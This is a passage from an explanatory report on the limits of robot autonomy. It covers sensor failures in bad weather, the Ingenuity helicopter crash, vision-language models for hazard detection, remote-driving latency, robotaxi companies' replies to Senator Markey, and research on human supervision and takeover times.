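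| Light snow | 88.5 |
| Heavy snow | 60.4 |

The low scores in sleet and heavy snow are a serious concern for any car that must work alone in those conditions. But weather cannot be the only cause of the differences, since fog would hardly make cars easier to detect. The recordings probably differ in their roads and traffic too. A score of 60 also does not mean that the system missed 40% of cars.

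The test covered cars up to 72 m ahead. With the delay and braking assumed earlier, a vehicle could stop within that distance from about 24 m/s, but not from a motorway speed of 30 m/s. The test also included no dust or smoke, so its scores are weak evidence of how well a harvester or a robot in a burning building would sense its surroundings.

Park and colleagues found that adding a sensor can make detection worse. In recordings where snow, rain or fog completely blocked the camera's view, adding the camera to lidar and radar lowered one system's score from 59.0 to 55.6 and another's from 38.8 to 25.4, because the software treated the useless images as valid data.

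The remedy was to train the software to estimate which parts of an image are reliable and to give the rest less weight. This brought the two scores back to 59.0 and 38.4, so the blocked camera no longer did much harm, though it did not help. When only part of the view was blocked, the camera raised the better system's score from 78.4 to 82.1.

Radar is often the best backup in bad weather. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) cites studies in which fog and rain had negligible effects on radar but moderate to severe effects on lidar and cameras, so its own simulated test leaves the radar data intact. This is reasonable for fog and rain, but the test does not cover cases where the radar fails too, for example because water or dust has collected on its cover.

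### The loss of Ingenuity

In January 2024, NASA's Ingenuity helicopter crashed on Mars because the ground below had too few visible features for it to navigate by. Signals took minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so people couldn't steer it remotely. *The Ingenuity Mars Helicopter Specified and Analyzed* (2025) describes how it estimated its own motion by adding up readings from inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. Small errors accumulate in this method, so the software also used a camera to track how far features on the ground shifted between images. It combined both results with height readings from an altimeter.

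Without visible features, nothing corrects the accumulated error. For example, a constant error of 0.05 m/s² in the measured acceleration would cause a speed error of 0.6 m/s after 12 seconds.

Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory designed the navigation camera system on the Mars helicopter Ingenuity for flat, pebbly ground and at most five flights. Ingenuity flew 72 times in almost three years and eventually reached an area of steep, smooth sand ripples. SpaceNews reports that the navigation system began having trouble on Flight 70 and forced an emergency landing on Flight 71. The helicopter touched down with a sideways speed of about 2.5 m/s, five times the design limit, but appeared undamaged.

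Ingenuity's Flight 72, on 18 January, was a short vertical hop to find out where the helicopter was. According to JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024), the helicopter climbed to 12 m, hovered, and began to descend after 19 seconds. About 20 seconds after take-off, its navigation system could not find enough features to track. By 32 seconds, the helicopter was on the ground and had stopped transmitting.

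JPL's engineers think it most likely that Ingenuity hit the slope while moving quickly sideways, and that the sudden tilt snapped all four rotor blades. Their data was limited, and SpaceNews reports that they could not rule out that fatigue or hidden damage from Flight 71 had broken the blades just before landing.

The sand ripples varied little and almost nothing moved, so the site was highly predictable by those measures. But such uniform terrain did not give the navigation system the visual information it needed. Ingenuity's other sensors could not replace the camera, because the altimeter measured only height and the inertial sensors could not correct their own drift.

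Ingenuity's accident is weaker evidence against autonomy in general. JPL notes in *Ingenuity's View of Sand Ripples During Flight 70* that the navigation system was not designed for the featureless terrain the helicopter was flying over. A pilot on Earth could not have rescued it, because the whole flight lasted about half a minute, less time than a radio signal takes to reach Mars.

People on Earth have been able to help Mars rovers with the same problem because a rover can stand still while they decide what to do. *Perception-aware Autonomous Mast Motion Planning for Planetary Exploration Rovers* (2019) reports that operators regularly pointed a rover's camera mast towards ground with more texture. Ingenuity could not wait in the air for such advice, and it needed the failing system to land safely. On Earth, markers can supply the missing features. For example, Watson and colleagues suggest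 fixing printed codes to smooth underwater walls.

### Detecting an object and understanding a situation

A robot with excellent sensor data can still misjudge a scene. *A Framework for Semantics-based Situational Awareness during Mobile Robot Deployments* (Ruan, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard model with three levels of awareness: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. For example, a robot may perceive a ladder and a pair of boots on one of its rungs. It must also comprehend that somebody is working overhead and project that a tool might fall.

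Ruan and colleagues tested a partial solution on a wheeled robot in a mock disaster site. Their software scores laser noise, hazard signs, radiation and signs of human activity, such as phones and keys, and combines the scores into one number. A high number means that a scene deserves the operator's attention, but it doesn't explain what is happening there. The scores also depend on clues that are easy to detect. The risk score, for example, relies on warning signs, so a leaking drum without a label wouldn't raise it. Ruan and colleagues write that robots may often still need a human operator to interpret complicated situations.

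Vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in words, are changing what robots can sense. Google released one for robots, Gemini Robotics ER 2, in July 2026. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that the model can now follow raw video and catch spills, slips and misalignments during a task, whereas earlier versions judged still images. It can also read more kinds of instruments, including digital displays and thermometers, and it improved significantly on tests of following safety instructions and working near people.

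Bad weather exposes a gap between caution and understanding. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ObsDriveBench*, put multiple-choice questions about real driving scenes to 14 existing models, using camera images and pictures made from lidar and radar data. They also trained a small model of their own, ObsDrive, on questions of the same kinds. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| What the model had to do | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | ObsDrive |
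|---|---|---|---|
| Judge how well a given sensor shows an object | 44 | 54 | 66 |
| Choose a suitably cautious action | 92 | Nearly 100 | 99 |
| Identify what is dangerous | 53 | 68 | 61 |
| Judge whether a path is safe | 54 | 72 | 99 |

The high scores for caution are less impressive than they look, because a model that always chose the cautious option would probably score just as well. A car that brakes in traffic without knowing where the danger is may stop in front of it.

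After training, ObsDrive scored 99% at judging paths, up from 52% for the model it was built on, but only 61% at identifying dangers, up from 55%. It may have learned patterns in the path questions more than it learned about risk. Models newer than GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are now available and may do better, but an engineer choosing one should still check its score on each task separately.

Some errors arise because a model does not relate what it sees to the robot's own body. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) describes collisions in which a wall filled the view of the camera on the robot's arm, but the model discounted the wall because the robot's body was behind the camera. In other cases, the model raised a false alarm about a person who was nearby but standing still or out of the robot's path. Models usually recognised the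 objects in these cases, so a better object detector would not have solved the problem.

*Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (2026) compared three models and found large differences in how well they predicted unsafe situations. Adding lidar data and measurements of the robot's own motion could improve the predictions.

Recognising a hazard is also different from avoiding it. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026) examines this difference using 91 hazardous household scenes in which a model has to carry out a task, not just describe what it sees. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) checks whether a model identifies the risk, chooses the right kind of response, such as calling for a person, and proposes a workable next step. It found safety weaknesses across sixteen models, although training on examples improved the two small models it reports on.

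Vision-language-action models turn images and instructions directly into robot movements. They often succeed on familiar tasks, but *VLA-GAUGE* (2026) argues that this is not enough to show that they can cope with new objects, instructions and scenes. *Colosseum V2* (2026) says they generalise less well than vision-language models.

More skill can make a robot more dangerous. *HazardArena* (2026) found that further training on safe tasks alone can make a model better at handling objects without teaching it which actions are hazardous. For example, a robot that practises pouring water into cups might also get better at pouring it over an electrical socket. Its success rate with cups would not show this, so a buyer would also need to see tests in which the right response is to refuse or stop.

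## How well a person can control a robot from a distance

A remote operator sees a robot's surroundings only through its sensors, so fog that obscures the camera images affects the operator too. When the robot cannot interpret a scene, handing control to a person helps only if that person would do better with the same sensor data.

Remote operators have some advantages over software. *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving* (Musicant, Kuperman and Barachman, 2025) gives two examples from driving, where a person can decide to cross a lane line to get past a blocked road and can follow a police officer's hand signals. *Tele-Traversability* describes a similar advantage off-road, where software that judges terrain only by its shape may mistake a bush for an obstacle. A person can make these decisions while the vehicle is stopped. Steering and braking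 depend much more on timing, so distance impairs them more.

### How far a robot moves before a command takes effect

If the picture takes 0.25 s to reach the operator and the command takes 0.25 s to return, the round trip is 0.5 s. A car at 15 m/s moves 7.5 m in that time, even if the operator responds instantly. People also need time to react. In the earlier formula for stopping distance, the delay therefore becomes the round trip L plus the operator's reaction time r:

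d = v·(L + r) + v²/(2a)

The table assumes a round trip of 0.5 s, a reaction time of 1.5 s and a deceleration of 5 m/s². The last column is for a robot that brakes by itself after a delay of 0.5 s.

| Speed | Distance during the round trip | Stopping distance with a remote operator | Stopping distance without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 m/s (2 mph) | 0.45 m | 1.9 m | 0.5 m |
| 4.5 m/s (10 mph) | 2.2 m | 10.9 m | 4.2 m |
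| 15 m/s (34 mph) | 7.5 m | 52.5 m | 30 m |

At 15 m/s, the operator's reaction time adds 22.5 m to the stopping distance, and the network delay adds 7.5 m. Even with no network delay, the operator would take longer to stop the robot than software that detected the same obstacle. The operator has an advantage only if the software misses the obstacle or misjudges it.

Some companies rule out remote driving. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, told US senator Edward Markey that remote staff at Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, cannot steer, brake or accelerate a truck.

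Tesla and Waymo let remote staff move a vehicle only at low speed, probably because a slow car covers so little distance. In its reply to Senator Markey, Tesla wrote that an operator can take control of a robotaxi only as a last resort and only when it is moving at 2 mph or less. The car then limits its speed to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car from a traffic lane to the shoulder of a fast road. A remote agent can prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph with its steering at a fixed angle. Waymo said nobody had used the tool outside training.

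Low speed makes it easier to stop in time but doesn't guarantee accurate steering. *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026) reports tests in which people drove a vehicle remotely on a banked road at 1.2 m/s, a slow walking pace. With a latency of 500 ms, the vehicle moved only 60 cm during the delay, but its inner wheel still crossed the lane border by 15 cm. A system that assisted the operator made such errors much smaller.

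### How much delay an operator can tolerate

Delay makes steering unstable because the operator responds to an error that has already changed. Suppose a car drifts to the left. The operator steers right, sees no effect and steers further. By the time the picture shows the car turning, it has turned too far, and the operator has to steer back. If the delay is long enough, each correction can be larger than the one before.

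Khalil and Kwon (2026), in *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency*, measured how suddenly remote driving can fail as delay increases. They had software steer a simulated car at 30 km/h from delayed video, instead of a person, so that the driver would respond to delay the same way in every run. The software completed every route when the video delay was 150 ms but fewer than half at 225 ms. Delaying the steering commands as well made the car fail sooner.

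The car moves only 0.6 m further in those extra 75 ms, so the distance alone cannot explain the collapse. Khalil and Kwon found that the car had begun to swing from side to side. A practised driver might predict where the car would be by the time a command arrived, but their software did not, so the figures do not show the limits for people.

*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a latency of only 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous. The figure comes from a 2019 simulator study with 28 drivers. According to Musicant and colleagues, driving in that study gradually worsened as the delay increased, but the decline was statistically significant only at round-trip delays of around 300 ms. A larger study might have detected harm at a shorter delay, so the result does not show that remote driving is safe below 300 ms.

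Newer experiments have found problems at similar or slightly shorter delays:

- Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, had ten people steer a simulated robot with a joystick. As the delay rose from 0 to 500 ms, they drove more slowly and strayed further from the path. The first significant decline came between 200 and 300 ms. Recordings of their brain activity changed earlier, between 100 and 200 ms.
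- In an earlier experiment by Musicant and two other colleagues, people drove on a simulated road between cities. They performed about as well at 150 ms as at 50 ms but significantly worse at 250 ms.
- Musicant, Kuperman and Barachman then tested 29 students on a city route with pedestrians, overtaking and traffic lights. The students did not drive significantly worse at 150 ms than at 50 ms.

In the city drives, the students had no crashes at 50 ms and three in each of the two sets of drives at 150 ms. That is too few crashes to tell whether the longer delay caused them, so the city result doesn't show that the delay was harmless.

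Chen, Wang and colleagues suggest 400 ms as the longest acceptable delay, because neither operators' speed nor their brain activity changed significantly between 400 and 500 ms. This limit seems too high, since operators were already slower and less accurate at 300 ms. The levelling-off may only mean that the operators had run out of ways to compensate.

All of these experiments used simulators, and most of the volunteers were young people with no professional experience of remote driving. A company that wants to drive vehicles remotely should focus its testing on delays of 150 to 300 ms, using its own operators and vehicles.

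### Unsteady networks and predictive displays

The delay on a mobile network also varies from moment to moment. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) reports that, in earlier research, operators coped better with small, steady delays than with highly variable ones. The evidence is mixed, since variable delay did not consistently worsen driving in the 2019 study of 28 drivers. Engineers can even out the delay by holding each video frame briefly before displaying it, which gives the operator a steadier picture but increases the average delay.

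*Measuring the Feasibility of Teleoperated Driving in Mobile Networks* (Neumeier, 2019) set a maximum latency of 250 ms, with 300 ms still tolerable. Test drives over about 5,200 km suggested that mobile networks of the time could support remote driving, but varied too much to do so everywhere and at all times. Although networks have improved since then, a company would still need to measure them along its own routes, because a car could reach a weak spot in the middle of a junction even if the network is good on average.

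A predictive display can hide part of the delay. It uses the vehicle's speed and direction to draw a marker where the vehicle should be now. The marker is ahead of the vehicle's position in the delayed picture by roughly the speed multiplied by the delay, so at 15 m/s with a 500 ms delay, it would appear 7.5 m ahead.

Musicant and colleagues describe an experiment in which a 500 ms delay reduced average speed by 30% and increased deviation from the path by 148%. With a predictive display, the delay reduced speed by 9% and increased deviation by 60%. The experiment had only five runs for each condition and no other traffic.

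In their own city test, the display did not help with a delay of 150 ms. Drivers braked harder in some situations, including left turns across oncoming traffic. One possible reason is that the marker disappears when the car stops, because speed multiplied by delay is then zero, and reappears as the car pulls away. The display also predicted only the movement of the driver's own car. A display of this kind cannot show a child stepping into the road until the camera's picture of that step arrives.

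### What the operator cannot see or feel

The network also limits how much the operator can see. Neumeier put the minimum for video from the vehicle at 3 Mbit/s, based on three cameras with a 90° view and a resolution of 640 by 480 pixels. Steering commands to the vehicle needed only 0.25 Mbit/s.

Such a picture contains little detail. Near the centre of the image, an adult 0.5 m wide and 1.7 m tall would be about 5 pixels wide and 18 pixels tall at a distance of 30 m. At 52.5 m, the distance a remote operator would need to stop from 15 m/s, the same person would be about 3 pixels wide and 10 pixels tall. Better cameras are easy to buy, but the operator sees the extra detail only if the network can carry it. Otherwise the software has to compress the video more heavily or send fewer frames.

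A picture from one camera is flat, so an operator reaching for a door handle may not be able to tell whether the gripper is 2 cm or 10 cm short of it. A second camera at the side would show the gap, but the operator would then have to watch two pictures.

In *Still Not Solved*, Rea and Seo (2022) reviewed research on remote-control interfaces and found this problem was common. Extra sensors and views do not always help, because people can attend to only so much at once. Some designers put each view behind its own tab, which makes the screen less crowded, but operators then take longer to reach the information.

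Rea and Seo note that a robot in extreme conditions often needs several specialised operators, and that even experts have trouble with basic collision avoidance. Seemingly simple tasks, such as turning a door knob, were still surprisingly difficult. Robots can do more by themselves now than when the review was published in 2022, so operators have fewer movements to control, but judging a scene from a flat picture is no easier.

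Remote operators also lose the sense of movement. A driver in a car feels the wheels slip or the brakes engage, often before the view changes much. Musicant and colleagues write that without such cues, remote drivers find it harder to judge acceleration, braking and the state of the road. A fixed-seat simulator also lacks these cues, but its users are in no danger, so it may not reproduce the stress of real remote driving.

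For robots that handle objects, touch matters more. Darvish, Penco and colleagues (2023), in *Teleoperation of Humanoid Robots*, distinguish one-way systems from two-way ones, in which the forces on the robot also act on the operator. Two-way control lets the operator feel a wall or a tight screw, but it depends on a good connection. If a robot's hand moves towards a wall at 10 cm/s and signals take 0.5 s to travel to the operator and back, the robot will have tried to push 5 cm into the wall by the time the operator's command to stop arrives. The robot therefore needs its own limit on force, even when a person controls all its movements.

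### Skill, and a different way to use it

Practice helps operators make up for some of what they cannot see or feel. *Tele-Traversability* reports that experienced operators tend to be better at predicting how a robot will behave on rough ground, and that they stay aware of the situation despite limited feedback. Novices rely more on explicit warnings and drive more cautiously, so an expert and a novice may make different decisions about the same slope. The robot may also assess the slope differently from either operator, because it senses the ground directly while they judge it from a screen. An operator may therefore avoid a slope the robot could climb, or override a correct warning.

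Practice at other activities may also help people control robots. Musicant and colleagues describe a test with 57 people in which those who played video games gained nearly twice as much from a predictive display as those who didn't. A company that compares its robot with "a person" therefore has to say what kind of person it means and how much training that person will get.

In *Task-Level Authoring for Remote Robot Teleoperation* (Senft, Hagenow and colleagues, 2021), operators looked through a camera on a robot arm, marked objects in the picture and chose actions such as "pick up", "pull" or "loosen". They could send one action or a short sequence, which the robot then carried out by itself. If something unexpected happened, the operators looked again and made a new plan.

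Eighteen people with some programming experience completed a variety of complex tasks this way with little training. Some of them were on the other side of the world from the robot. They significantly preferred the system to more direct forms of control. Because the robot handled the timing of each movement, network delay no longer affected its accuracy. However, the operator can use only the actions that designers have built in. A robot programmed to pull a drawer but not to lift it slightly would be stuck if the drawer jammed.

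### What seven companies told Senator Markey

Most robotaxi companies also avoid continuous remote control. In February 2026, Markey asked seven US companies what their remote staff do. The table combines their replies with follow-up figures his office obtained. A dash means his office published no figure.

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case | Can remote staff drive the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|---|
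| Aurora | – | – | No |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms | No |
| Motional | 300 ms from the vehicle, 80 ms to it | – | No |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – | No |
| Tesla | – | – | Yes, at up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | 150 ms within the US, 250 ms from abroad | – | No, apart from the 2 mph prompt |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms | No |

These delays are one-way, whereas the 300 ms in the 2019 driving study was for a round trip. If the return journey takes equally long, Waymo's round-trip delay is 300 ms within the US and 500 ms from abroad. A remote driver would have to wait for both directions, whereas Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) compares only the one-way delay to the blink of an eye. Waymo's figures are also medians, so half of its delays are longer.

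These delays would be a serious problem if people were driving the cars remotely, but the companies say they are not. In a typical case described by Motional, a car meets unusual traffic controls at a pick-up point, stops, sends a description of the scene and proposes a plan. The remote agent approves the plan or suggests another, and the car checks its surroundings again before it moves. Waymo told Markey that an exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average, including the agent's time to review the request and answer, so saving a tenth of a second on the network would hardly shorten it.

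Advice can still be wrong, or out of date by the time it arrives. All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. This is plausible when the vehicle can detect the danger, such as a cyclist who has since moved into the suggested path. It is much less convincing when the vehicle requested help because it could not interpret the scene, since it may be unable to recognize a wrong answer. Markey's office cites a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information.

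The office also notes that no research or federal standard has established what latency would make remote assistance dangerous. A single threshold may be impossible to find, because the danger depends on whether the vehicle can wait for advice. A minute's delay is safe for a taxi parked at the kerb but not for one stopped across a railway line.

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often remote staff intervene. Waymo and May Mobility called the figures confidential business information, and May Mobility added that figures from different companies would not be comparable. That is a fair objection to ranking companies, but one company's rate over time would still show whether its cars were needing less human help.

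Waymo wrote that its cars were requesting help less often per mile, and that they resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles had fallen from about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%. This suggests that its cars have become much better at passing such obstacles, but the total number of interactions could have risen or fallen. Cruise, another robotaxi company, confirmed in 2023 that its cars needed human assistance every four to five miles.

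Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that Markey has asked the federal road-safety agency to investigate and is working on legislation to regulate remote assistants.

### Robots that nobody can steer in time

Mars is the strongest example of a place where robots need autonomy even though nobody can predict everything they will meet. People cannot drive a rover from Earth in real time because a radio signal takes between 3 and 22 minutes each way, as the distance between the planets varies from about 55 million to 400 million km.

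An operator could move a rover one step at a time and wait for a picture after each step. Remote operators on Earth often resort to this "move and wait" method when delays are long. With a round-trip signal delay of 20 minutes and steps of 1 m, a rover would cover at most 3 m an hour. If it could drive itself at 4 cm/s and spent half its time stationary while it scanned the ground, it would cover 72 m an hour.

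Operators therefore send instructions for a whole day. Senft and colleagues describe this as the opposite extreme from direct control, because the robot has to carry out a long program without any help. People on Earth study the latest images and choose where the rover should go and what it should examine. During the drive, the rover makes the decisions that cannot wait for an answer from Earth. It has to find rocks in its own camera images, steer around them and stop if it cannot continue safely.

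Senft and colleagues note that long programs give people fewer chances to react to something unexpected and require expert programmers and a robot with advanced sensing. A rover that stops at an unfamiliar obstacle soon after it sets off may lose most of a day's driving. But it can stop safely, which the Ingenuity helicopter could not do in flight.

Radio signals can reach a robot in a mine almost instantly, but rock may block them altogether. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran a competition called the Subterranean Challenge until 2021 to encourage teams to build robots that could map and explore tunnels, caves and underground parts of cities with little human help.

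In *Robots in mine search and rescue operations*, Bakzadeh, Androulakis and colleagues (2026) credit such competitions with valuable advances in navigation, mapping and cooperation between robots. But they point out that none reproduced the conditions of a coal mine, where methane may explode and the ground may still be moving after an accident.

A review of 15 coal-mine rescue robots from the past three decades concludes that they are still far from operating reliably on their own in mine disasters, and that people must oversee them and intervene. Only one of the 15 has a record of several real deployments, and information about what went wrong is fragmentary. The evidence is therefore too limited to show how well a modern autonomous robot would do in a real mine disaster.

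A need for human intervention does not create a working radio link. Rescuers can use a cable, which keeps the operator connected but limits the robot's range and may catch on debris. Without a cable, designers have to decide in advance what the robot will do when it loses contact:

- It can stop and wait. This is simple, but it could leave the robot stranded where no signal will ever reach it.
- It can return to the last place where it had a signal. This requires a reliable record of its route, and a new rockfall may have blocked the way.
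- It can finish exploring and report when it comes back. This can bring back information from beyond the range of the radio, but if the robot breaks down, nobody will know where it is.

Robots can also work for short stretches between contacts with their operators. In DARPA's earlier Robotics Challenge, according to Senft and colleagues, teams of highly trained operators studied data from a robot and chose its next action, which the robot could carry out even over an unstable connection. This would suit a rescue robot that keeps losing its signal for a minute or two, but not one that has to spend an hour behind rock without a signal.

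Water delays communication with a robot and limits how much data can be sent. Radio signals fade quickly in water, so robots without a cable usually communicate by sound, which travels at about 1,500 m/s in seawater. A signal takes about 2 s to reach a robot 1.5 km away and return, and the sound link can rarely carry live video. If a robot without a cable cannot continue, it may be able to float to the surface in open water but not inside a flooded tunnel, which is a good reason to keep a robot on a cable there.

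Autonomy is easier to accept in remote places when the robot moves slowly, can stop safely, and has no bystanders near it. A Mars rover meets all three conditions, so its mistakes may be very expensive but will not injure anyone. A mine rescue robot usually moves slowly too, but it may come across injured miners, and a spark from its motors could ignite methane even when it is standing still, so it needs explosion-proof equipment as well as a safe way to stop.

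Driverless vehicles on public roads meet these conditions far less often. Aurora's trucks share fast roads with other drivers, and stopping in a traffic lane could cause a crash. Aurora told Markey that if nobody answers a truck's request for help, the truck will make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. Waymo wrote that a car that loses contact can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over.

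Markey's office objects that this assumes the vehicle can reach the roadside without advice. Waymo's engineers seem to have considered the same possibility, since the company has a tool for moving a car onto the shoulder at 2 mph. But the tool needs a working connection, so it cannot help a car that has stopped in a traffic lane and lost its link.

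## What a supervisor can catch, and how many robots one person can look after

Most of the companies that answered Senator Markey keep people on call and leave the driving to the software. Supervising a robot this way may not be easier than driving it, because the supervisor has to notice a problem, understand it and act in time, often after a long period with nothing to do.

### Why watching is harder than doing

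The classic argument about supervising automation comes from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with industrial plants where operators were expected to take over from automatic controls in abnormal conditions. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to the operator. The operator therefore keeps the hardest cases but loses the routine work that used to provide practice.

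Manual skill fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly and with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. After a long period of watching, the experienced operator may perform like the inexperienced one. The lost skill matters because operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong and the process needs unusual actions.

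An operator who takes over also needs to know what has been happening. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to act immediately has very little information to work with.

People have trouble watching for rare faults. Citing experiments on vigilance, Bainbridge writes that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person can no longer effectively watch a display on which very little happens. An automatic alarm can detect faults instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working.

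Forcing people to stay active does not necessarily make them pay attention. Bainbridge points out that operators can fill in a log without noticing what the numbers are. Railways have had similar trouble with pedals and buttons that drivers must press regularly to show they are awake. According to *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026), drivers can learn to press them out of habit, even when they are no longer fully aware of what is going on.

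A supervisor cannot check every decision, because the software may weigh more information than a person could, and faster. Bainbridge concludes that the supervisor can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Someone watching a delivery robot, for example, can see that it is passing too close to a pram but cannot check the hundreds of other paths it rejected.

Her advice depends on how much time a failure allows:

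- If stopping is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down.
- If the process can be left for several minutes, a person has time to work out what is happening and shut it down by hand.
- If there is less time, operators may manage with responses that they have practised often on a realistic simulator.
- If the failure takes only seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable. If that is impossible and the cost of failure is unacceptable, nobody should build the system.

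Bainbridge also suggests that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because their operators rarely get to practise. This applies well to a robot that fails once a month, but less to a remote assistant who answers requests from robotaxis all day, since Bainbridge notes that frequent alarms give operators plenty of experience. But even a busy assistant may have had little practice with the rare requests that matter most.

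### What happens when the automation fails

A later meta-analysis of 18 experiments found that more automation improved routine performance but made people worse at taking over when it failed. Nine of the experiments measured how people performed after the automation broke down completely, and in five of those, people did worse when more had been automated. The decline was greatest when the automation went from presenting information to choosing actions.

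Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, tested this with 204 students in a simulated air traffic control task. For half the students, the software highlighted aircraft on converging paths at the same altitude, and the student decided whether the aircraft would come too close to each other. For the other half, it resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft higher. Both versions missed the same 6 of 30 conflicts.

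Students supervising software that resolved conflicts by itself took 12.1 seconds longer than the other group to fix the conflicts it missed. They did not overlook significantly more of these conflicts, and they raised fewer false alarms.

The software in this experiment failed about once every 15 minutes, so the students were regularly reminded that it could fail. Without reminders that frequent, a supervisor whose robot makes one serious mistake a month would probably do worse.

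The experiment also shows that it is hard to predict which supervisors will do badly. In an earlier experiment by Griffiths and colleagues, people responded more slowly after their trust in the automation had risen, but the new experiment did not replicate this. Across both groups, students were more likely to fix a missed conflict when they trusted the software more than usual, and less likely when they reported more fatigue or a heavier workload than usual.

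Professionals may not show the same trade-off. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, had licensed crews carry out realistic tasks in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. With more automation, the crews' awareness of the situation improved, and their performance after failures did not show the expected decline. Critics have objected that the experiment used an unsuitable kind of automation and did not measure routine performance. Even so, the experiment is a good reason not to apply results from students directly to trained crews, who work in teams and follow familiar procedures.

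### How long a person takes to take over

Most measurements of takeover times come from cars that drive themselves until they signal the driver to take control. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* describes an analysis of 520 takeover cases in which the mean time ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies and averaged 2.72 seconds. In 1,143 cases reported by four vehicle manufacturers, the means ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds.

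A car moving at 30 m/s travels about 82 m during a takeover that lasts 2.72 seconds, and nearly 600 m during one that lasts 19.79 seconds. The longest times come from particular experiments and don't represent typical drivers, but the range is too wide for one figure to represent takeover time.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a meta-analysis of 129 studies, found several conditions associated with faster takeovers:

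- The situation was urgent.
- The driver was not holding a device or looking at another task.
- The driver had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment.
- The request came as a sound or vibration, instead of only as a visual signal or not at all.

The average and the spread of takeover times also rose together, so conditions that slow the average driver probably slow some drivers a great deal. In their slides *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) warn that the analysis used mean times, while collisions come from the outliers. They add that the comparison between studies shows only correlations, and that it covers how quickly people took over but not how well they then drove.

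A driver can take over quickly but badly. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites research showing that mental load and understanding of the situation also affect the quality of a takeover. For example, a driver might grab the wheel within a second and steer into a lorry in the next lane.

Some cars give drivers almost no time to take over. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles* reports tests of two real cars in situations their software could not handle. When the cars began to drift out of their lanes, they alerted the driver to take over only about half a second before crossing the line. The paper gives 2.72 seconds as the generally accepted minimum for a safe takeover, but that figure is an average, so many drivers would need longer.

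All of these drivers were sitting in a car or a simulator, with the road in front of them. A remote supervisor who has just been looking at a different robot must first work out where this one is and what it is doing. Remote staff will usually need longer than the drivers did, so designers should not use the drivers' times as estimates for them.

### How often the robot errs, and how hard the errors are to fix

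Lin, Krishnan and Li (2023), in *The Impacts of Unreliable Autonomy in Human-Robot Collaboration*, studied supervision of an actual robot. Thirteen people used a remote robot arm to put three coloured objects in their matching boxes, and did so in three ways. With manual control, they moved the arm themselves. With shared control, they moved it close to the object or box, and the software did the precise grasping and placing. With supervised autonomy, the software did the whole task while they confirmed its actions or corrected its errors.

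When the software made no errors, supervised autonomy was much the best:

| | Manual | Shared | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for the task | 116 s | 83 s | 44 s |
| Workload reported by participants (0–100) | 65 | 37 | 7 |
| Share of the task spent looking at the relevant parts of the picture | 71% | 63% | 48% |

Twelve of the 13 people preferred supervised autonomy, although they watched the robot least when using it. This did no harm while the software was reliable, but a person who looks at the relevant parts of the picture less than half the time could easily miss an error.

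In the second part of the study, Lin and colleagues introduced one, two or three errors into each trial's six actions. In some trials, the robot chose the wrong object or box. In others, it missed its grasp or put the object down slightly off target. Correcting a wrong choice of object was generally more work for the person, because the arm had to travel further.

More errors generally made the task slower and more tiring, but when errors were frequent, five of the 13 people still preferred supervised autonomy, as many as preferred manual control. Twelve were more willing to use the autonomy if its errors were missed grasps than if it chose the wrong object. The effort of fixing an error therefore mattered to them as well as the number of errors. Designers may be able to make a robot's errors easier to undo even if they cannot make them less frequent.

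Supervisors caught or repaired most of the errors. Only 7 of 78 trials failed with supervised autonomy, compared with 5 of 78 with shared control, a difference too small to mean much. But most participants were experienced video game players, and every trial in this part was short and contained at least one error. The study is therefore good evidence about correcting errors, but weak evidence about whether supervisors would stay alert through hours of correct work to catch one mistake.

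*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people supervising AI software agents, found that users were more likely to detect a hidden defect if it came immediately after a visible failure. This advantage shrank when the agent completed even one task correctly between the failure and the defect, which suggests that vigilance fades quickly. If robot supervisors behave the same way, one alarming mistake will not keep them alert for long.

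### Watching continuously and answering requests

So far, the supervisor has been someone who is meant to be watching. A person on call does a different job and can catch different errors:

| What goes wrong | Someone watching continuously | Someone on call |
|---|---|---|
| The robot cannot decide what to do and stops | Can help | Can help after the robot asks |
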